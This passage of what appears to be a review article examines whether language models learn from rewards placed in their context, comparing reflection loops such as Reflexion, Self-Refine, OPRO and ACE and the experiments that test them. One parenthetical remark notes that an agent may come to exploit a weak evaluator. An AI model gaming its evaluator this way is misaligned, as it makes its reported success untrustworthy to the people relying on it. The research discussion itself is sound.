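Still, the reward has a much clearer role here than in Reflexion. The model predicts rewards from the recorded ones, and ordinary code picks the option with the largest predicted total. Reversing the rewards in the record should therefore reverse the agent's preferences, if the model bases its predictions on the record rather than on the hints or its own expectations.

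### Reading as a hidden weight change

Some theorists argue that a model does something like gradient descent just by reading examples. If so, changing text might differ less from changing weights than it seems to. The best-known result, from von Oswald and colleagues' *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), concerns *attention*, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw information from other tokens.

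Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) give a version of this result in *Learning without training*. The context contains pairs of numbers (x, y), and the model has to predict y for a new x. They choose the weights of a single attention layer so that its prediction exactly matches that of a linear model after one step of gradient descent on the squared error. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a linear model y = wx that starts at w = 0, and a step size of 0.1. The gradient is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10, so one step moves w to 1. With no change to its own weights, the attention layer would predict 3 for x = 3, halfway from the linear model's starting prediction of 0 to the correct answer of 6.

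The exact equivalence shows that a linear attention layer can implement gradient descent, but not that a language model does. It assumes numerical inputs, suitable weights, and attention without the usual softmax. It also assumes that each example comes with the right answer. A score for the model's own attempt contains less information than the right answer, and the setting doesn't include written reflections.

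Dherin and colleagues also prove a much more general result, which does cover reflections. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer passes into a small feed-forward network whose first operation is to multiply by a weight matrix W. Let A(x) be the attention output for a token x without some piece of context, and A(C, x) the output with it. The same final output results from removing the context and adding the following matrix to W:

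ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The proof takes one line, since multiplying W + ΔW by A(x) gives W A(C, x), which is what the network would have received with the context present. ΔW is the product of a column and a row, so it is a *rank-one* matrix, a very restricted kind of change. For example, let W be the two-by-two identity matrix, and suppose the context moves the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 2). ΔW then has a 2 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. The network never performs this update, and the theorem is only that the output would be the same if it did.

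In this simple case, the result holds for any text, including Reflexion's notes, as long as A(x) isn't zero. Dherin and colleagues extend it to stacks of layers with the usual shortcut connections. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with the context matched those with the altered weights to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result further and again finds a rank-one update, but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

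The theorem holds for any text, whether useful, harmful or irrelevant, and even for a network with random weights, so it shows little about learning. Dherin and colleagues show that the updates from successive tokens have the form of gradient descent, but they also point out that this is a matter of algebra. Any sequence of weight changes can be written as descent on some loss chosen to fit it. That loss need not be related to the reward, so descending it need not raise J.

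In a transformer trained on regression problems, the hidden updates and ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This is some evidence that the hidden updates can serve a purpose, but the examples were again numerical and had correct answers.

Unlike a real update, the hidden update ΔW also depends on the token x. In the example above, that ΔW would not affect a token whose attention output without the context is (0, 1), although the context might well change how the model handles that token. A note therefore corresponds to a different weight change at each token. Dherin and colleagues tried to replace these changes with one fixed change, fitted to up to 100 queries. In a single-layer model on regression tasks, the approximation improved with more queries. So a single weight change can sometimes approximate the effect of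 a text, but in general it can't reproduce that effect exactly.

### An attention layer that learns from rewards

These results don't involve rewards, but those in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) do. The setting is a *bandit*, a task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of K actions and receives a noisy reward that depends only on the action. The context lists the past actions and their rewards as numbers.

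They begin with a teacher algorithm that improves its policy from this list. In its simplest form, the logit of action a after t rounds is

z_a = (κ / t) × the sum of (r − λ) over the rounds in which the agent chose a

where r is the reward in a round and κ and λ are constants. The teacher applies a softmax to the logits and mixes in some random exploration. Yu and colleagues describe λ as a penalty on actions the agent has chosen often. It also works like the baseline in the three-strategy example, since an attempt with a reward of 0 contributes −λ and makes the failed action less likely.

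The formula consists mostly of sums over the context, which linear attention computes well. Yu and colleagues train a single linear attention layer to reproduce the teacher's logits on many bandits. They prove that the layer with the lowest possible training loss matches the teacher's policy for every history, even when the reward function is new. The proof assumes that the training bandits are varied enough and contain enough exploration relative to the noise. A second theorem gives a similar guarantee for a sufficiently large finite training set, with high probability. To check this, they train a layer on 100 runs of 30 rounds with ten actions. On 64 new bandits, the difference between its policy and the teacher's shrinks to the limits of numerical precision.

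They also prove that the effect of a single false reward fades over time if κ is small enough, because each new round adds evidence and reduces the weight of earlier evidence. A false written note, by contrast, keeps its full effect until something contradicts, edits or removes it.

This is the closest the theory comes to reinforcement learning in a frozen model, because the rewards in the context determine how the policy changes. But the layer learned to do this from a teacher that already did it. The theorems don't show that training on ordinary text gives a language model the same algorithm, and Yu and colleagues explicitly don't claim that a deployed language model is equivalent to any particular algorithm. The theorems also don't cover written reflections, because the context in them contains no words.

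Yu and colleagues also built a practical method for mathematics questions. In each round, a language model writes 16 answers. The program gives a reward of 1 to every answer that agrees with the majority and 0 to the rest, and the model summarises the reasoning behind each. The program then picks the summary that makes the model's next answers most consistent, as measured by their entropy, and adds it to the context with its reward. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 11.1 to 30.1 per cent.

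| Version of the method | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Model without the loop | 11.1 |
| Loop without rewards or selection by entropy | 6.2 |
| Loop with rewards, without selection | 5.8 |
| Loop with selection, without rewards | 19.3 |
| Full method | 30.1 |
| Full method, with rewards from the correct answers | 38.2 |

Including rewards in the context made no real difference when the program didn't select the summaries, but added about 11 points when it did. Selection, which ordinary code performs, accounts for more of the gain than the rewards do. In OPRO, the program also decides which past solutions the model sees. The results fit the theory in that rewards can help, but they don't show whether the model uses them as the teacher algorithm would.

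### Append, rewrite, edit or test

In a reflection loop, the rule for changing c is a design choice that affects how well the agent keeps earlier progress. Reflexion appends each note and drops the oldest when the memory is full. Appending can't garble existing notes, but notes can contradict each other, and the oldest is dropped even if it is the most useful.

Rewriting the whole text lets the model resolve contradictions, but each rewrite risks losing everything the text has accumulated. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites its accumulated advice after each task. They ran it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps the text was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model condensed the text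 to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved with no advice. Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. Their example shows that one update can erase the gains from the 60 before it, but it is a single case study and doesn't show how often this happens.

They also describe a slower problem, *brevity bias*, in which repeated optimisation gradually makes instructions short and generic. In earlier work on generating software tests, the optimised prompts kept converging on near-identical instructions to test that the code behaves as expected. Such an instruction applies to every program, so it gives the model little guidance on what to test.

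The ACE method edits the text in small pieces. The text is a list of entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or did harm. After a task, one model call extracts lessons from the attempt and another turns them into new or revised entries. Ordinary code merges these into the list, so no model has to reproduce the whole text.

ACE raised the average AppWorld score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 59.5 per cent with updates after each test task and no answer key, compared with 51.9 for Dynamic Cheatsheet. The two methods differ in more than how they edit, so small edits may not explain the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues also fed ACE deliberately harmful reflections. The agent still did better than it did with no advice, except when every update was adversarial. A bad entry in a long list evidently does less damage than the note that rules out C, which is perfectly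 obeyed.

Another safeguard is to test each new text and keep it only if the score rises. If the loop could measure J exactly, this rule would guarantee that J never falls, though the loop could still get stuck where every available change lowers J at first. But estimating J takes many attempts. In the three-strategy example, distinguishing the correct note (J = 0.25) from the original policy (J = 0.10) at two standard errors takes about 50 attempts with each, or about 100 attempts in total to confirm a note that came from one failure.

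Vassilyev and colleagues compared several of these designs under the same conditions. GEPA, a prompt optimiser from Agrawal and colleagues (2025), rewrites whole prompts and keeps candidates according to their scores on a validation set. A slightly simplified ACE makes small edits without testing them. A third method adds several techniques from weight training, such as basing each update on several failures and returning to tasks the agent has failed before. In every method, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the diagnoses and edits for two weaker agents, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ("Lite") and GPT-5.4 Nano ("Nano"). The scores are for tasks held out from optimisation. In RewardBench2, the agent judges which of several responses is best.

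| Score (%) | AppWorld, Lite | AppWorld, Nano | BrowseComp+, Lite | BrowseComp+, Nano | RewardBench2, Lite | RewardBench2, Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 78.0 | 81.5 | 28.9 | 40.7 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| GEPA | 82.7 | 76.2 | 35.3 | 48.7 | 79.2 | 76.5 |
| ACE | 83.3 | 86.9 | 37.3 | 50.0 | 79.2 | 62.7 |
| ACE with all additions | 89.3 | 89.1 | 37.3 | 51.3 | 82.4 | 69.8 |

Most of these changes clearly improved the policy on fresh tasks, but two of the updated texts made the agent worse. GEPA's test didn't prevent this for Nano on AppWorld, where the validation set had only 56 tasks. With so few, the score of an agent that solves 80 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points, so a candidate can easily pass by chance. According to Vassilyev and colleagues, ACE did worse on RewardBench2 because rules about procedure, learned from failures, can get in the way on a task that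 calls for a single judgement.

Using Claude Opus 4.6 as editor complicates the comparison with reinforcement learning, because some of the gain may come from the stronger model's own knowledge, passed to the weaker agent as advice. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by using DeepSeek-V3.1 for every role.

The starting text matters too, because the additions to ACE help most when the loop starts with nothing. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks, after 30 updates from an empty text, ACE reached 44.2 per cent without the additions and 72.4 per cent with all of them. When both versions started with nine good entries, they differed by 0.9 points.

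Vassilyev and colleagues also followed Lite's progress on 57 AppWorld tasks. Under every design they tracked, the agent eventually solved each task at least once, but it never solved more than 93.0 per cent with any single text. Even under the steadiest design, an average of 12.3 per cent of the tasks were ones the agent had solved within the last five updates but now failed. The researchers interpret this as forgetting, but chance could produce the same pattern. An agent with a fixed 80 per cent chance of solving each task would solve nearly all of them at least once in five runs, yet fail about 20 per cent on any given run, without forgetting anything. Running each text several times would distinguish forgetting from chance.

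One of the additions, meant to reduce forgetting, is a log where the editor records what it changed and why, which entries seem to work and which explanations it hasn't yet confirmed. Vassilyev and colleagues compare this log to *momentum*, a technique in weight training that averages recent gradients so that one unusual batch can't reverse the direction of the updates. With only the log added to ACE, Lite had solved all 57 tasks at least once by the tenth update, sooner than with any other design, and its score on the AppWorld test tasks rose from 83.3 to 88.1 per cent.

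## Where the reward comes from and how it enters the loop

Whether a loop appends, rewrites or edits its text, an evaluator has to judge how well each attempt went. The resulting reward can affect the loop in three ways. In *stopping*, the program ends the loop once the reward is high enough. In *selection*, the program uses the reward to decide which attempts or texts stay in the context, in what order, and which one to return. Only *reading* requires the model to use the reward, which appears in the context for the model to take into account when it writes.

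### Stopping, selection and reading

| | Stopping | Selection | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | The loop ends when an attempt passes | None, since the memory keeps the newest notes, good or bad | The model sees the mark, and any test results, before it writes a note |
| Self-Refine | The loop ends when the model's own feedback approves the draft | Only for acronyms, where the program returns the draft with the highest self-awarded score | The model reads its own criticism |
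| OPRO | The loop ends when scores no longer improve | The program keeps the best 20 solutions and sorts them | The model sees a score beside each solution |

In Reflexion, reading the reward influences the reflection less than the table may suggest. With a pass/fail evaluator, the self-reflection model runs only after a failure, so the reward it reads is always the same and gives it no information about what to write.

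Stopping once the evaluator accepts an answer can raise a model's final score even if rewards don't change its policy. If the evaluator is always right, the program keeps correct answers and retries only the wrong ones. Some retries will succeed by chance, and none can lower the score.

Selection can also work without the model reading the scores. Suppose OPRO's model only writes variations on the instructions it sees, and a variation scores as well as the original on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of eight variations will then beat the original by about 7 points on average. The program keeps this one, and the next variations start from it. Reversing the scores would make the instructions worse, so the reward does determine the direction of the change, but the learning happens in the program's sorting rule. Similarly, in the mathematics method of Yu and colleagues,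 removing selection lowered accuracy more than removing the rewards did.

If the scores are noisy, some of those 7 points are luck. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, OPRO scored each instruction on a fifth of the task's examples, at most 50. At a true accuracy of 80 per cent, a score from 50 examples has a standard error of almost 6 points. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy on the examples used for selection was often 5 to 20 per cent higher than on the test examples. In two runs with a separate validation set, however, validation accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on the selection examples, so the scores, though inflated, still helped to pick out better instructions.

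Reading probably contributes something too, since hiding the scores made OPRO's proposals worse, but measuring how much takes experiments that alter the rewards.

### When the evaluator is weak

Shinn and colleagues took Reflexion apart on 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust. They removed either the tests that the model writes for itself or the notes it writes after a failure:

| Version | Problems solved (%) |
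|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 60 |
| Notes without tests | 52 |
| Tests without notes | 60 |
| Tests and notes | 68 |

The agent did better than a single attempt only when it had both tests and notes. Without tests, it couldn't check whether its program already worked, so it kept revising and sometimes broke correct code. With tests but no notes, it could stop early and see the errors, but its fixes didn't address them.

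This is some evidence that the notes themselves help, because the version without them also retried and gained nothing. But each step of 8 percentage points is only four of the 50 problems, and a score of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points. The order of the four versions could easily change in a second run.

The model's own tests were much less reliable on MBPP, where Reflexion lowered the score, than on HumanEval. Of the programs that passed these tests, 1.4 per cent were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3 per cent on MBPP. At the MBPP rate, an agent whose submissions all passed its own tests would solve 83.7 per cent of the problems, less than 4 points more than GPT-4 already solved in one attempt (80.1 per cent).

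The tests made errors in the other direction as well. When a program failed them, it was nevertheless correct in 40 per cent of cases on HumanEval and 59 per cent on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues consider this less harmful, because the agent may realise that the test is at fault and keep its code. A wrong program that passes ends the loop immediately, and the agent never gets a chance to reflect on it. (An agent may also come to exploit a weak evaluator, which is a different problem from being misled by it.)

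Self-Refine has a similar problem in mathematics, where the model is its own evaluator. It gained 0 points there with GPT-3.5 and 0.2 with both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Madaan and colleagues trace this to the feedback, which for ChatGPT was "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases. Only 74.8 per cent of ChatGPT's first answers were right, so even if all the remaining feedback went to wrong answers, it must have approved at least three quarters of its mistakes. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 per cent, so ChatGPT could evidently fix some of the errors it missed on its own.

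### The self-correction critique

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that outside help of this kind accounted for several published gains. They studied *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the researchers used an answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right, while in the other the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

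| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Self-correction with answer key | Two rounds without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

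Every score rose when the loop used the answer key and fell when it didn't. Huang and colleagues object that the loop uses the key to decide when to retry. The model retries only wrong answers, so accuracy can't fall, and anyone who already had the key wouldn't need to ask the model.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with plausible wrong options, and asking the model to find problems seems to have pushed it towards them. With three other wordings of the request, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5 per cent to between 88.0 and 91.0.

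The objection applies to Reflexion's results on HotpotQA, which used an answer key between trials. It doesn't apply to HumanEval, where the model wrote its own tests, and it is weaker for the simulated kitchen, where the environment signals that a task is complete. A loop that uses an answer key can still be reinforcement learning, which always assumes that rewards come from somewhere. An ordinary reinforcement learner uses rewards to form a policy that can then act without them. But Reflexion's HotpotQA score comes from the same questions on which the key guided the retries.

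Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in Self-Refine's test of writing a sentence that contains up to 30 given words. The instructions for the first draft didn't clearly require all the words, but the feedback pointed out the missing ones. In their replication with GPT-3.5, first drafts written with the original prompts scored 53.0 per cent, rising to 61.1 after self-correction. When they told the model at the start to include all the words, first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. At least for this task, much of Self-Refine's gain came from feedback that clarified a requirement the first prompt had left unclear.

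They limit their conclusion to reasoning and accept that models may be better at judging the style or safety of a text than the correctness of an argument.

### Does the content of the feedback matter?

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested the loops on puzzles whose answers a simple program can check. GPT-4 had to colour 100 small graphs so that no two connected points shared a colour. It solved 16 in a single attempt, but only one when it criticised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In 40 of the runs with self-criticism it produced a correct colouring at some point, but it never recognised one. In 39 of those runs it reported a clash between points that weren't connected, and in the other it reached the correct colouring just as the rounds ran out.

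A loop with a correct checking program solved nearly 40, and it made little difference whether the checker listed every error or only told the model to try again. The model also solved 40 when it made fifteen independent attempts and the checker picked out any correct one.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the comparison to more puzzles, again with GPT-4 and 100 instances of each. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. The loops ran for up to 15 rounds.

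| Instances solved (%) | One attempt | Self-critique | Correct checker, pass/fail only | Correct checker, first error named | 15 independent attempts, with checker | 25 independent attempts, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

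Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from making enough guesses and having a reliable checker. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, independent guessing did as well as a loop in which the model read its past failures. Stopping and selection explain those results, with no visible benefit from reading the failures.

Blocksworld doesn't fit this conclusion. Naming the first error raised the score to 87 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for pass/fail feedback and 68 per cent for 15 independent attempts. With 100 instances, these gaps are too large to put down to chance. Self-critique helped there too. GPT-4 was a better judge of these plans, rejecting only 15 per cent of the correct ones, compared with 96 per cent in graph colouring and 97 per cent in Mystery Blocksworld. The model can therefore use detailed feedback on some tasks, but the feedback that helped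 in Blocksworld described the mistake, which gives much more information than a reward. Pass/fail feedback alone was no better than independent attempts on any task except perhaps the Game of 24.

### How far the finding still holds

These experiments used models from 2023, before companies trained models to reason at length and check their work before answering. The blanket claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet", no longer holds, but models still often make an answer worse when they review it.

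In the broadest recent test, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models, some of them trained for reasoning, to revise their answers without feedback. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

Zhang splits the change in accuracy into the errors that a revision repairs and the correct answers that it spoils. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers repaired, and H the share of right answers spoiled, then

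change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, started at 79.5 per cent on GSM8K. When it revised its answers, it repaired 48.1 per cent of its errors and spoiled 4.2 per cent of its correct answers, for a gain of 6.5 points. If it had started at 95 per cent with the same two rates, it would have lost about 1.6 points. Revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of A = R / (R + H), where R is the repair rate and H is the spoil rate, or 92 per cent here. A more accurate model can therefore lose accuracy by revising at the same rates, because it has fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to spoil.

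A model's errors may also get harder to correct as it improves. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones.

Some of the gains in Zhang's test may not reflect better reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent on GSM8K, but the starting score is so low for school mathematics that the second pass may partly have fixed answers marked wrong because they were unfinished or badly formatted. A length limit also affected Phi-4-reasoning-plus, cutting off its reasoning in about half of its first answers. The model corrected 27 wrong answers on GSM8K and made 31 correct ones wrong, but it gained 7.3 points on Corr2Cause.

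The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different requests to revise the same BoolQ answers, and accuracy fell on average with all five. It fell least with neutral wording, while pressure to change the answer made models abandon more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tries to avoid such pressure with a critic prompt that tells the model not to assume the answer is right or wrong, and to report only errors it can identify.

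A better rule for when to revise can sometimes remove the harm. Zhang trained classifiers to predict whether a revision would help, based on the first answer and the model's confidence in it. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent when it always revised, but rose to 86.0 per cent when a classifier decided whether to revise. But on Corr2Cause, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder-30B kept the first answers and missed a gain of almost 28 points. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the records don't establish that the evaluation data were fully independent.

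*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares errors in a model's own output with errors from outside, and finds that most models correct the outside ones more readily. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced models' blind spot for their own mistakes by 89.3 per cent on average, without any training. Several reasoning models already begin with such a word when they respond to their own errors. So models have some ability to correct themselves, and training or a prompt can bring it out.

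This can't help with an error that comes from missing knowledge. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through language, calls the quality of feedback the main bottleneck and notes that a critic that shares the writer's blind spots will miss the same errors. In RefineBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 gained little or nothing alone but did well with specific feedback, which fits this view. Neither RefineBench nor Zhang's test covers the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may judge their own work better.

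### Solved at least once

Many reflection loops report the share of tasks solved by trial 1, trial 2 and so on. With a reliable evaluator this share can only rise, since a solved task stays solved. Suppose an agent has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task on every attempt and learns nothing. The chance that it succeeds at least once in n tries is

1 − 0.7ⁿ

which is 30 per cent after one try, then 51, 66, 76 and, after five, about 83. Plotted on a graph, this looks like a learner making fast progress at first and slower progress later. If a loop with written notes solved 88 per cent of the tasks within five trials, the notes would have added about 5 points. Comparing the result with a single attempt would suggest a gain of 58.

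The fair baseline is therefore the same model with the same evaluator and the same number of independent attempts, but no notes. Researchers have to run this baseline rather than calculate it, because the formula assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose the agent has a 60 per cent chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its first attempt still succeeds 30 per cent of the time on average, but it will solve only 49 per cent of the tasks within five tries and can never solve more than 50. A loop that solved 70 per cent would therefore have learned something, even though its score is lower than the formula gives for five independent attempts.

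An agent without notes stops improving once only the tasks it can't solve are left. Extra attempts may therefore explain some of Reflexion's early gains on the household tasks, but they are less likely to explain the tasks it solved after the comparison agent had stopped improving.

The baseline also needs enough randomness. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time gains little from retrying, and a note might help it merely by making the next attempt different. A loop that keeps its history also uses more compute for the same number of attempts, because the model has to read a longer prompt each round. Independent attempts all start from the same short prompt, which made it practical for Stechly and colleagues to try 25 of them.

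If the loop has no outside evaluator, the natural baseline is a majority vote among the same number of answers, which doesn't use one either. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers. On GSM8K, two rounds of debate used nine responses and reached 83.0 per cent, while a vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2 per cent. Voting works only when the right answer is common enough to win. In the four puzzle domains, a vote among 15 answers always scored within 2 points of a single attempt.

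## Experiments on whether models learn from rewards in their context

A loop can beat the same number of independent attempts even if the model doesn't learn from its rewards, because reading past attempts may help by itself. Reward interventions, which keep the attempts and change the rewards, can separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the attempts. Most of these experiments study *direct in-context reinforcement learning*, in which the model reads its raw past attempts with their rewards and writes no reflections. Song and colleagues conclude that language models can do reinforcement learning this way. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* that the attempts account for most of the improvement and the rewards for very little.

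### Attempts and scores in one prompt

Song and colleagues prompt the model with the task, an instruction, and as many past attempts as fit in the context, each with its rewards. The instruction is either to explore, by giving a response completely different from all earlier ones, or to exploit, by giving a response that earns a higher reward. One version of the method alternates between the two instructions, and another lets the model choose.

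In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 writes the solutions and, with a different prompt, scores each step from 0 (24 is now impossible) to 3 (24 is certainly possible). One attempt with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 began with 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6. Both steps scored 3, because the remaining numbers, 4 and 6, multiply to 24. The model then added them instead, and this step scored 0. The scores in this example show which step to change, so they give much more information than a single mark for the whole attempt.

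| Method | Game of 24 problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 6 |
| One long attempt with retries inside it | 47 |
| Reflexion | 44 |
| Self-Refine | 47 |
| Best of N independent attempts | 49 |
| Attempts and rewards, model chooses the instruction | 84 |
| Attempts and rewards, instructions alternate | 90 |

The loops ran for 50 attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. This is a fair comparison with independent attempts, because a correct checker picked the best of those too. Independent attempts solved 49 of the 100 problems. If all the problems were equally hard, 50 attempts with a 6 per cent chance each would have solved about 95, so the model had almost no chance on about half of them by itself. The loops solved 90, which suggests that the context changed the policy.

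The method also did best in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. Its best score on each task averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine, 75 for independent attempts and 74 for Reflexion. Results on competition mathematics were less consistent. Qwen3-32B solved 33.3 per cent of the problems from one competition, HMMT, with this method and 23.3 per cent with Reflexion. But with its reasoning mode on, the model solved slightly more AIME problems with Self-Refine than with this method (83.3 against 80.0 per cent).

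### Removing the rewards

To test whether the rewards matter, Song and colleagues set them all to 0, and performance fell. It also fell when the context kept only the last three attempts. A third version, which removed the rewards and always asked for a different response, did significantly worse than the full method, so they argue that the method does more than produce varied answers to pick the best from.

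These ablations are less conclusive than they look. Replacing every reward with zero gives the model false information, because it marks good attempts as worthless. The exploration-only version lacks both the rewards and the instruction to exploit, and either absence could explain its lower score. The main curves show the best result so far, which can rise because attempts get better or only because they get more varied. None of the ablations flips the rewards or assigns them at random.

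A test on unseen text provides stronger evidence. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. After 200 rounds the loop reached 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts, 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.46 for Reflexion.

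The model couldn't have remembered these abstracts, but each score gave it a little information about them. The improvement over 200 rounds is consistent with the model using that information. But ROUGE-recall doesn't penalise extra words, so the model could also have raised its score by writing longer drafts that covered more of the likely vocabulary. It might have learned to do this from the scores, or it might have drifted towards longer text after reading its own drafts. Repeating the test with the scores shuffled among the drafts would help to tell these explanations apart.

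Song and colleagues also tested how reward labels affect attention in Qwen3-32B. They took five past attempts at each of 100 writing tasks, randomly labelled each attempt with a reward of 1 or 10, and measured how strongly the model attended to it. The baseline was the same prompt with every reward set to 1. Of the 2,048 attention heads they examined, 597 responded to the label at the 5 per cent significance level, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of the heads that responded, 249 attended more to attempts with high rewards and 348 to attempts with low ones.

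Because the labels were random, the difference in attention must come from the rewards, not the quality of the writing. However, the experiment didn't measure whether these heads affect the next answer or improve it.

### False rewards

Kwon and colleagues replaced the rewards with false ones. In their first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B worked on 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks: HumanEval+, MBPP+ and ScienceWorld. It made 50 attempts at each programming task and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. The reward for a program was the share of unit tests it passed. They compared five conditions:

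- *True*: each past attempt appears with its real reward.
- *Flipped*: the best possible reward becomes the worst and vice versa.
- *Random*: each reward is a random draw from the rewards that occur in the task.
- *Absent*: the attempts appear without rewards.
- *No memory*: the model tries again each time without seeing past attempts.

The model did clearly better with memory and true rewards than with no memory, but it improved about as much when the rewards were random or absent. With flipped rewards, it did slightly worse than with true ones on both programming benchmarks, but still much better than with no memory on all three benchmarks. Flipping the rewards in REINFORCE would have pushed the policy towards the worst attempts.

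True rewards did not differ significantly from random or absent rewards on any benchmark, but each benchmark had only 40 tasks, so the uncertainty is large. On HumanEval+, true rewards scored 3.7 points higher than absent ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.0. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that such intervals don't rule out a small benefit, but this one also includes benefits that are not small. Their significance tests also leave out the flipped condition, the most informative of the false ones.

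Flipping the rewards is more informative than randomising them, because even ordinary reinforcement learning can improve a model with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards. One improved more on average than the other, although the rewards couldn't have favoured either. What a model already knows can therefore affect the outcome even when training updates its weights. If a method improves a model under random rewards, the improvement didn't come from the content of the rewards, but the method could still be reinforcement learning.

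The first experiment has another weakness. The model's attempts enter its memory, so the conditions soon differ in their attempts as well as their rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a fixed memory of five attempts, all sampled independently in advance. Six models each worked on 30 problems from both programming benchmarks, which gives 360 pairs of a model and a problem. For each pair, they averaged the scores over repeated samples and sorted the results into three groups:

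| Result | Pairs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards did no better than no memory | 213 | 59.2 |
| True rewards beat no memory, but not both random and flipped rewards | 133 | 36.9 |
| True rewards beat no memory, random rewards and flipped rewards | 14 | 3.9 |

Only 14 pairs were sensitive to the rewards by this definition, but the count probably understates their effect. If the rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would still beat both false versions by luck at least a third of the time, or in about 49 of the 147 pairs that improved. The much lower count suggests that many scores were tied. For example, a problem that the model solves every time under all three versions goes into the second group, even though better rewards couldn't have raised its score.

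In the first experiment, where the memory grew, reward-sensitive tasks made up half of the improvement on MBPP+, which is also hard to distinguish from luck. The fixed-memory result is still evidence against a large, general effect of rewards, but 3.9 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often rewards matter.

The experiment also shows that some models gained little from seeing their own attempts. GPT-5-mini improved on 39 of its 60 problems, but Llama-3.1-8B improved on only 10.

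### How much a reward changes what the model repeats

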